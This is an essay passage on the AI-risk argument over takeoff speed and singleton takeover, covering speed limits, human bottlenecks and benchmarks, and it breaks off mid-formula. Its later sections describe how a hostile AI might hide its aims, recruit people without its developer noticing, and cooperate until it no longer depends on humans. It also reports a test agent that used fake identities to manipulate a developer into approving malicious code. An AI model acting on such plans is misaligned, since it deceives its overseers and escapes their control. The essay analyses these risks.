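# The argument that AI is too slow or too limited to be a threat, and the fast-takeoff reply

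## What is the fast-takeoff picture, and on what grounds is it dismissed?

In discussions of AI risk, *takeoff* means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In the best-known disaster scenario, takeoff is fast. A single system improves itself over days or months, gets far ahead of every rival and ends up ruling alone. Many AI researchers, executives and commentators find this far-fetched. They object that machines are too slow, too narrow in what they can do, or too badly outnumbered, since any one machine would face billions of people and many other machines. Some also conclude that advanced AI poses no serious danger at all.

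### From Good's machine to the singleton

Accounts of the scenario usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, sometimes dated 1965). I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been the chief statistician on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was still enthusiastic about building it, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival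 depends on doing so early.

The loop in Good's argument is now called *recursive self-improvement*. AI helps build more capable AI, which then contributes more. Good assumed that the loop compounds, but it could fizzle out if each round yields a smaller gain than the last, and people who have written growth equations for it disagree about whether it would. The explosion also doesn't have to happen inside one machine. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who begins his own analysis with Good's paragraph, distinguishes "local" from "distributed" intelligence explosions, and his long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson was largely about which to expect.

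The idea of a lone ruler comes from a different line of thought. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used *singleton* for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. A singleton can also contain many different independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, partly because human organisation has already grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond, but he gave no deadline. AI is one possible shortcut, because an agency with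 a decisive technological lead could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed that shortcut at length. A project goes through takeoff, comes out with a *decisive strategic advantage* (a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else), and uses it to form a singleton. With the tacit steps written in, the route to catastrophe has seven premises:

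1. Someone builds an AI that can do AI research about as well as its human makers, and does so soon enough to concern people now alive.
2. That AI speeds up the making of better AI, and the gains compound instead of fizzling out.
3. The takeoff that follows is fast.
4. One project or system gets through takeoff well ahead of everybody else.
5. Its superior intelligence converts into power over people, institutions and physical things, so that the lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.
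6. The holder uses this advantage to shut out rivals for good, and becomes a singleton.
7. The singleton's aims are bad for people, who can no longer correct them.

The argument needs its last premise because Bostrom held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and other coordination failures that a divided world may be unable to solve. A bad one would be free of the usual checks on a badly run state, which other states can overtake or invade and which its people can leave.

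A critic has to refute only one premise to defeat the argument. Even a reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, would put the chance of all of them being true at about 21%.

### What counts as fast

Premise 3 depends on the word "fast", which people use in several ways. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that Bostrom measured takeoff by the real time that passes between human-level AI and superintelligence. He thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to solve the problem of alignment (getting AI to pursue what people actually want). The research group AI Impacts lists his categories: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. Below, "fast" is used a little more loosely to mean days to months, and "slow" means years to decades.

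In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* defines fast takeoff as the negation of this. World output now grows by about 3% a year and so takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves much faster world growth than anyone alive has seen. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would be easier to build than the real thing, so somebody would build it first, and it would already change the world a great deal.

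A "slow" takeoff in this usage means a smooth one, which can still be over quickly. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term for this reason, and suggests that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time because capable AI is around to help earlier. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. According to the essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. That is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's time-based categories, but the essay's author had previously called the same kind of scenario slow.

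### Four meanings of "too slow"

Someone who says that AI is too slow to be a threat may be making any of four claims. *Slow thinking* is the claim that a machine takes too long on each problem. *Slow action* is the claim that, however quickly a machine thinks, building things, running experiments and persuading people still take just as long. *Slow progress* is the claim that each generation of AI improves little on the last or takes long to arrive. *Distant danger* is the claim that AI that could threaten anyone is decades or centuries away.

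How fast an AI thinks, how fast it acts, how fast it improves and how soon it becomes dangerous can all vary independently. Imagine an AI engineer that designs and builds factories, and suppose it becomes dangerous once it can keep a whole supply chain going without people. If it takes a month over a drawing that a human finishes in a day, but its robots put up the building overnight, every new version is far better than the last, and the dangerous version is due next year, then only its thinking is slow. If it draws in a second but then waits a year for the walls to go up, with everything else unchanged, only its action is slow. It might also draw and build quickly but barely improve between versions, yet already be so close to the dangerous level that next year's version crosses it. Or it might draw, build and improve quickly, but be so far below the dangerous level that reaching it still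 takes fifty years.

The four claims also count against different premises. Distant danger counts only against the date in premise 1, so the rest of the argument still applies to whoever is alive at the time. Slow progress counts against premises 2 and 3. Slow action counts mainly against premise 5, but also against premise 3 if better AI requires new chip factories or physical experiments. Slow thinking bears on the same two premises. Evidence for or against one claim settles little about the others. For example, we can't infer how long a chip factory takes to build from how fast a chip switches.

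### The other two grounds, and who holds them

The "too narrow" objection is that AI systems do some tasks brilliantly but fail at neighbouring ones, or fail unpredictably, and so never become the general, reliable agents that premises 1 and 5 require. The "too singular" objection disputes the assumption that one machine acts against everybody. One version denies premise 5, on the grounds that a lone machine lacks the physical means, money and allies to do much against billions of people. Another denies premises 4 and 6, on the grounds that many AI systems of comparable power would hold each other in check, in what writers call a *multipolar* world.

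*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) catalogues who makes such arguments and how, using transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Its interviews typically run for two or three hours, and its guests include many of the best-known people on both sides. The paper's first version covered 463 transcripts up to April 2025. Two language models separately broke each speaker's case into a chain of premises and a conclusion, adding any unstated premises the argument needed, and a third model settled the differences. In the revised version, this produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of opposed arguments, judged that 7,526 of them conflicted, and looked for the points where each pair first diverged. They then merged arguments that shared a causal story into a catalogue of 143 "mechanisms" across three debates. Seventy of these concern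 existential risk, and the researchers themselves sorted those under five questions.

One of Truong and colleagues' worked examples sets Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun's case includes most of the grounds for dismissal. He argues that superintelligence will come gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, and that engineers will add guardrails as they go. He rejects the fear of a single event in which one machine takes over, because many actors will be building AI, good systems can be set against rogue ones, and breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely and that extinction allows no second try. Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether AI arrives gradually enough for guardrails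 to keep up, whether good systems can contain bad ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a mistake nobody survives. The first two are disputes about premises 3, 4 and 6, while the third would remain even if LeCun were right about both.

That pattern holds for the existential-risk debate as a whole. The two sides mostly accept the same facts and values, and disagree about what will happen and why. Forecasts' share of the points of conflict was about 15 percentage points higher than their share of all premises. The share was about 8 points higher for causal claims and 20 points lower for statements of current or past fact.

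The catalogue lists eight optimistic mechanisms under the question of how quickly decisive capability can emerge, and they appear in 21 chains of argument. The table matches each mechanism to the premises listed earlier.

| Optimistic mechanism | Chains | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 1 |
| Extinction scenarios assume a simplicity that real AI and complex systems lack | 3 | 2 and 4 |
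| Step-by-step development lets engineers add controls | 2 | 3 and 7 |
| Self-improvement needs computing infrastructure that takes years to build | 2 | 3 |
| Improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere | 1 | 2 |
| AI cannot survive without human infrastructure | 1 | 5, and whether extinction would follow |
| AI adds nothing meaningful to bioweapons work | 1 | 5, or a separate route through human misuse |
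| Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI | 1 | 5 |

Almost half of these arguments rest mainly on the claim that the danger is far off, usually combined with the complaint that present AI is narrow. Nobody in this part of the catalogue argues that machines think slowly. The multipolar objection is listed under a different question, about control. In three chains of argument there, rival AI systems would restrain each other, and in another, open source and competition keep capabilities near equilibrium.

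The pessimistic side has five mechanisms in 35 chains, and surprisingly few of them match the scenario that the sceptics reject. Good's loop appears in one mechanism, that self-improving or self-replicating AI escapes control, with 10 chains. The largest, with 11, is the much looser worry that powerful technology of every kind, including biotechnology and nanotechnology, outgrows human wisdom. Nine chains hold that AI advances faster than safety work, and four that the damage from a failure grows with the capability of the system that fails. None of the five mechanisms requires a singleton. The most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, with 14 chains, is that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. This argument needs something close to premises 5 and 7, but it does not specify how long the takeoff lasts.

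These counts measure only how often guests made an argument, not whether it is right. They come from one podcast, where more than 60% of the people discussing AI risk were academics or technology executives and about 88% were men. A language model also supplied part of each chain. The catalogue is still the best available list of what people argue.

### One route among several

The most frequent optimistic argument in the table is that AI progress is narrow and gradual, and true general intelligence may need major new breakthroughs, so an AI catastrophe "is not imminent or credible". If catastrophe depends on general intelligence, it may follow that catastrophe is not imminent. But the claim that it is not credible also requires the assumption that no catastrophe is possible while AI stays narrow or improves slowly.

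The same catalogue contains candidates for such a path. Seven guests argued that a few companies or states with powerful AI could use it to surveil and control whole populations, which requires neither self-improving AI nor AI with its own plans. Three thought AI would make mass destruction possible for people who want it. Six expected AI to match people in one role after another until humans were no longer necessary, which could happen at any speed. Two feared that many networked AI systems would develop goals that nobody designed. This last path begins with the existence of many AI systems, which people who raise the multipolar objection find reassuring.

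A sceptic can refute the fast-takeoff route by showing that one of its premises is false. To conclude that there is no danger, the sceptic must also find a false premise in every other route to catastrophe. LeCun attempts part of this. On bioweapons, he argues that a language model adds little to a search engine and that the laboratory work needs real expertise. On mass persuasion, he argues that people will have AI assistants that filter it out. The other side has the same burden, because describing a path to catastrophe does not show that it could happen, and each path needs its own evidence.

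## Do machines think and act too slowly?

Machines would be much easier to control if they took longer than people to form a plan, or if they formed one quickly but then had to wait for the rest of the world. Few sceptics claim that machines think slowly. The evidence so far supports a speed advantage over humans, but one much smaller than the factor of millions that people on the other side sometimes take for granted because electronic circuits are so much faster than nerve cells. The delays after a plan is formed are a more serious objection.

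### How fast does a machine think?

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the best-known version of the hardware comparison, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, whereas processors can communicate at the speed of light. Bostrom inferred that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel. A computer can take billions of steps in sequence, which should help with problems that don't split into parallel parts.

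But a processor core does only a handful of arithmetic operations in one clock cycle, while a large language model may need hundreds of billions of them to produce one *token*, the word or part of a word that it writes at each step. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, each token takes ten milliseconds, or 20 million cycles of a 2 GHz clock. A neuron at top speed fires twice in that time. Producing a token takes far more work than one firing of a neuron, so this comparison doesn't measure speed of thought either, but it shows how much the relative speed of machines and brains depends on the unit used.

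Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk. They suppose that the work of one neural step might take a thousand transistor operations. If transistors switch a billion times a second and neurons fire a hundred times a second, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. That ratio depends on the figure of a thousand, which is only an assumption.

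Output speed is easier to interpret. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a model producing 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute, some 30 times the speed of ordinary speech (150 words a minute). But many current models also write a long stretch of hidden reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 20 hidden tokens for every visible one, its visible output falls to about 214 words a minute, or 1.4 times the speed of speech. People usually aren't solving hard problems when they chat, though, and a mathematician may think for a week before writing a page. It is fairer to compare how long a machine and a person take to finish the same job to the same standard.

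*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such job in unusual detail. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, had a pre-release Claude model from the AI company Anthropic translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 agents ran at once, and together they wrote 690 million tokens over 11 days, or about 730 a second. If all 64 had run the whole time, each would have averaged only about 11 tokens a second, or roughly 500 words a minute. Each agent's true rate while working was higher, because fewer agents ran for some of the time and they often had to wait for other programs to finish. Still, a single agent in this project worked nowhere near a million times human speed.

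The whole project took eleven days, and at its peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. By that estimate, the agents were about 33 times as fast.

Much of that came from copying, which Bostrom also listed among the advantages of software: one can copy a program as often as the hardware allows, and the copies can share what they learn by exchanging files, whereas each new person starts out helpless. But *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that adding minds helps only if they can work on separate parts, and that communication between minds is less efficient than communication within one. Sumner ran into problems with coordination two minutes after starting the agents on all 1,448 files. One agent put everyone's unsaved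 changes into storage, another took them out again, and then an agent ran a command that discards changes altogether. He had to forbid those commands and split the agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the project. A port divides well because most files need the same treatment, but a long proof in which every step depends on the last would gain much less from 64 agents.

### Thought experiments about speed

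Measured speed-ups on present jobs are a poor guide to what a much faster mind could do, so people who worry about speed often turn to thought experiments. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people on Earth notice stars flickering at a rate of one bit a second. Six weeks of flickering make up one picture, and the next picture starts ten years later. Slow and fairly unintelligent aliens are running our universe as a simulation and trying to teach us to talk. With generations to think about each message, people work out the physics of the aliens' world, hide their intelligence and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrived in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. From the start of the conversation, all this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion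 years for humanity.

That makes the humans about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, which is 6,000 times the ratio in Bostrom's hardware comparison. The story also assumes that humanity sticks to one plan for half a billion years and that the important tricks work. It is more realistic about data, because the humans can't replace missing observations by thinking for longer. Most of the scientists on Earth study the first picture for years and are still left with two rival theories. They need the second picture to rule one out, and the third forces a major change in the other. Until the tiny machines exist, the humans also depend on an alien's hands, which move at alien speed.

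In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends showing people a slowed-down video of a crowd on a railway platform, in which hardly anyone seems to move. He then asks them to imagine AI deciding and acting ten million times faster than people do. One year for us would be ten million years for the AI, and it would see people as nearly stationary, much like plants. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video. Those who watched it spent considerably longer thinking up their own ideas of how things might go wrong.

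This is evidence that the video gets people thinking, which was Critch's aim, but it doesn't show how fast AI will be. Several commenters found a speedup of ten million times implausible because of the heat and computation required, and one suggested that the argument still mostly works at 100 times. Another calculated from the frame rates that the film was probably slowed only about 26 times. If so, the Bun port had a larger speed advantage over its human alternative than Critch's viewers had over the crowd.

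The argument is weaker when it moves from fast decisions to fast actions. A faster computer doesn't make a drone fly faster. One commenter noted that the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so moving it 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy, and nobody builds drones to withstand that. A mind that thinks 100 times faster may therefore spend most of its time waiting for physical actions to finish.

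### When only part of a job gets faster

Computer designers have a formula for this kind of waiting, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a machine does 80% of a 100-hour job 100 times faster, that part shrinks from 80 hours to 48 minutes. The other 20 hours remain, so the job takes 20.8 hours, a speed-up of about 4.8 times. Even an infinitely fast machine would only raise the speed-up to 5 times. To make the whole job 50 times faster, the machine would have to do about 99% of it 100 times faster.

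Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a process stays the same and can't overlap with the rest. But people may find a way to automate the slow part, do it alongside other work, or skip it. Software development is a good place to see whether this happens, because AI already writes a lot of code while people still do much of the checking and releasing.

Writing the code for the Bun port took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but nothing worked at that point. The agents then cleared about 16,000 compiler errors (places where the code was not valid Rust). Getting every test to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor took from about 8 May to 14 May, more than half of the 11 days. Sumner had also forgotten to pay for a faster disk, so a single slow search could freeze the machine for minutes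 and leave dozens of agents waiting.

Fifty-five days after Sumner merged the new code, ordinary users could still get it only as a preview. By then his team had done 11 rounds of security review with AI and fixed 19 known regressions (features that the port had broken). But people were already relying on the code, because Anthropic had built it into Claude Code, its programming tool, in June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy.

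Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, and the figure of three engineers working for a year is his own estimate. The job was also very well suited to AI. The agents had the old program as an exact guide to what the new one should do, and a test suite with more than a million checks to catch their mistakes. Hardly any job outside software comes with that much feedback, and most software jobs don't either.

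*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied more typical work, at a software company that was keen on AI and put no limit on how much its developers could use it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double, within a year, the number of *pull requests* they completed. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before it enters the product. The data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, but reached that level only in the tenth month after the order.

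Not all of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, both statistically uncertain. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Even the largest of these figures is far below 33. Adoption also helped more in newer code, raising output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

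The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. By Amdahl's law, review should have become the bottleneck. Instead, the company changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss subtler damage.

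This matters for the argument about danger because human checking is one of the delays that are supposed to keep machines slow, and it slows them only while people are willing to wait for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than with AI itself. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share reviewed by someone else fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

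Code that has been written and reviewed still has to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

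| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If writing code was about a quarter of the original job and became 17.3 times faster while nothing else sped up, then by Amdahl's law releases would rise 1.3-fold. This estimate is rough because the 17.3 figure is based on lines of code, which measure volume rather than time saved, but the rest of the work clearly limits the overall gain.

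Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. To see what this implies, suppose a stage uses upstream output *X* and human effort *H* with equal weights:

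*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. If *X* then grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, the first term vanishes and *Y* rises only to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Amdahl's law has the same form with an exponent of −1 instead of −3, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and there the limit would be 2. On this estimate, growth in *X* alone has raised software output less than Amdahl's law would predict.

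Users add another delay. The researchers found more new apps than before in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no rise in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need time to find them.

Someone who expects AI to move fast can accept all of these numbers, because the limit of 1.26 holds only while human effort stays fixed and necessary. If AI can do a stage without people, human effort drops out of the formula and the limit no longer applies. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, the researchers expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves. The company in He and colleagues' study had already handed much of its reviewing to AI. The two studies are good evidence that AI has so far sped up whole jobs much less than single tasks, but weaker evidence that this will continue.

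### Experiments, factories and permission

Outside software, some of the limits on AI's speed are physical. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to be extremely powerful, but he discussed these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and asked what would hold them back. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Data is scarce in some fields, such as particle physics, and some systems are too chaotic to predict very far ahead. Even a very intelligent system can't change the laws of physics. Complying with laws, running clinical trials and getting people's consent also take time.

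Amodei forecast that AI would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up from AI that thinks up to 100 times faster than people. The forecast is still bold, because by Amdahl's law a job can become ten times faster only if the parts that can't speed up take no more than a tenth of the present time. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, two for thinking and analysis and eight for experiments and trials. Thinking 100 times faster would save just under two years. Most of the time saved in a tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come from running fewer, better or more simultaneous experiments and from quicker approval. Amodei thought AI would get around many of these limits over time, even if they slowed it at first.

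In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel listed the slowness of experiments among the things that might prevent runaway progress, along with the rate of economic growth and the speed of light, and judged that none of them would. They were mainly discussing AI research, where most experiments run on computers, though these may be in short supply. Their argument would be harder to make for medicine or manufacturing.

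A chip factory takes years to build, and its machines come from specialised suppliers who depend on other suppliers. An AI could improve the plans in an afternoon, but the concrete would still need time to set and suppliers would still have to deliver the machines. The AI would also need land, money, electricity and permits, which people own or have to approve. Firms and governments are often slow to adopt new technology even when it works.

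Even good instructions don't immediately give someone the skill to follow them. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

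The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial rules out a dramatic benefit for beginners from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one. It didn't test the much stronger models of late 2026 or people already skilled at lab work.

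### Ways around the slow parts

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, where laboratory work can take months or years. But DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out during the previous half century. A fast mind needs little new laboratory work where scientists know the underlying laws and the calculations are manageable, or where a lot of data already exists, but elsewhere somebody has to collect the data first.

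Running experiments in parallel helps in a different way. A thousand cell cultures that each need a week will all be ready in a week, so a researcher can test a thousand ideas in the time it used to take to test one. This does nothing for a sequence of ten experiments in which each depends on the one before, which still takes ten weeks. Better planning might reduce the ten to four. I would expect few fields to

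 need only one round.

An AI without a body could get people to do physical work for it. Commenters on Critch's post suggested that it could hold a thousand online jobs at once, phone thousands of people while giving each its full attention, and use the money to set up companies with human employees. Its plans would then advance as fast as human industry, which has been fast enough for everything people have built or destroyed so far. Others replied that recruits take time to persuade, that some would tell others about the plan, and that the AI would have to do all this without anyone at its developer noticing. There is some evidence that AI agents will at least try such methods. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in an unusually permissive security test, an Anthropic agent invented fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into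 approving malicious code, with no known harm resulting.

Thinking faster is an advantage even when both sides act at the same speed. One commenter compared it to a war or a commercial rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year to make decisions. That side's soldiers and lorries would move as fast as the enemy's, but it would nearly always be responding to a situation that had already changed.

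Robots could take over physical work without needing wages or persuasion. They face the same limits on energy and motion as any other machine, and existing factories would have to build the first large batches. But robots could get more done than people without moving faster. Apart from time spent on charging and repairs, a robot could work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as someone with a 40-hour job.

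Some harms barely involve the physical world. Breaking into computer networks, stealing data, committing fraud and spreading propaganda can all happen at machine speed, except when the attacker has to wait for a person to click on something. For these attacks, the fast share in Amdahl's law may be close to 100%, while defenders who need people to approve repairs are still slowed down. The damage would depend on what the computers control, but slow factories and laboratories would do little to limit it.

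### Could an AI do without human industry?

An AI that turned against people would also be in difficulty if it still depended on them for electricity and spare parts. How serious this is depends largely on how much equipment the AI needs. In one hypothetical case, everyone dies tomorrow, and an AI as capable as a great scientist survives on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last for 30 years, and chips can last for decades if kept cool and clean. Houses and data centres would be full of both. Each chip and panel that the robots salvaged could run another copy of the AI, and the robots could build more robots from scrap. The AI could eventually make its own chips by much simpler methods that are too slow for a commercial factory, since it would have no competitors and plenty of time.

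The opposing view is that an AI of this ability would probably need a data centre, at least at first. Without staff, the power grid would fail within days, and a few salvaged solar panels couldn't replace it. The robots would also wear out and have to repair one another, with nobody making new parts. On these assumptions the AI would have days or weeks to become self-sufficient, rather than the decades that the other view allows. The dispute remains open because nobody knows how little hardware such a system could run on, or how soon robots will be able to maintain themselves.

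Both sides can agree that an AI which needed human industry would be foolish to wreck it. This dependence is a good reason to doubt a takeover within days, and it would give people time to notice a problem and shut the system down. It is less reassuring over a longer period, because an AI with hostile aims could cooperate until robots and automated factories could replace the people it relied on. Companies already have commercial reasons to build those robots and factories, so the AI might need to do little except wait.

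## Are AI systems too narrow or too unreliable?

An AI that cooperated for years while it waited for robots would have to stick to one plan, cope with surprises and hide its aims from people who worked with it daily. Many sceptics doubt that anything like today's systems could do this. Some think current methods can't produce general intelligence. Others think that models do well on tests but badly at real work, or that they can't learn on the job as people do. If any of these objections holds, it counts against premise 1, which requires an AI that can do research about as well as its makers, and premise 5, which requires one that can turn intelligence into power.

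### Can current methods get there?

LeCun has long held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, and he thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of the physical world that it can use to plan. He has also made a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token after another, and each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't be right. If these errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

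(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. But current models often get the answer right after reasoning for far more than 10,000 tokens, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, most likely the one about recovery. The agents that ported Bun made thousands of mistakes but still produced a working program, because the compiler and the tests showed them what to fix.

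In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the philosopher Barry Smith and the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe argue that human intelligence is an ability of the brain and body together, a complex system whose behaviour keeps changing in ways that no mathematical model can capture. Smith and Landgrebe conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models. They think training a model on examples doesn't solve the problem, because examples of such a system's past behaviour don't represent its future behaviour.

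Much of this could be true without the conclusion following. Nobody can predict the weather a year ahead or what a particular person will say next week, but a machine could do a human brain's work without predicting or copying one. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling how grandmasters think. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, but models now converse well enough that defending this claim depends on what "master" means. Their argument is strongest where circumstances keep changing and old examples mislead, which is also where the objection about learning on the job applies.

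Arguments that something is impossible in principle are hard to test, but people have also set more specific barriers, and AI has quickly overcome several of them. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small game-like worlds without instructions, to test whether AI can make sense of an unfamiliar environment. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, but the score on the standard harness is the fair comparison.

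FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had a similar history. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. The scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but faulty problems can't explain most of the gap.

LeCun could fairly reply that computer games and mathematical proofs have little to do with the physical world. These results make it risky to treat a score near zero as evidence of a permanent limit, at least where a computer can check the answer, but they don't show that current methods lead to general intelligence.

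### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on a single test are hard to convert into anything a non-specialist cares about. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI, therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

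1. METR collects well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from quality checks.
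3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them if necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, it can be written as

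chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

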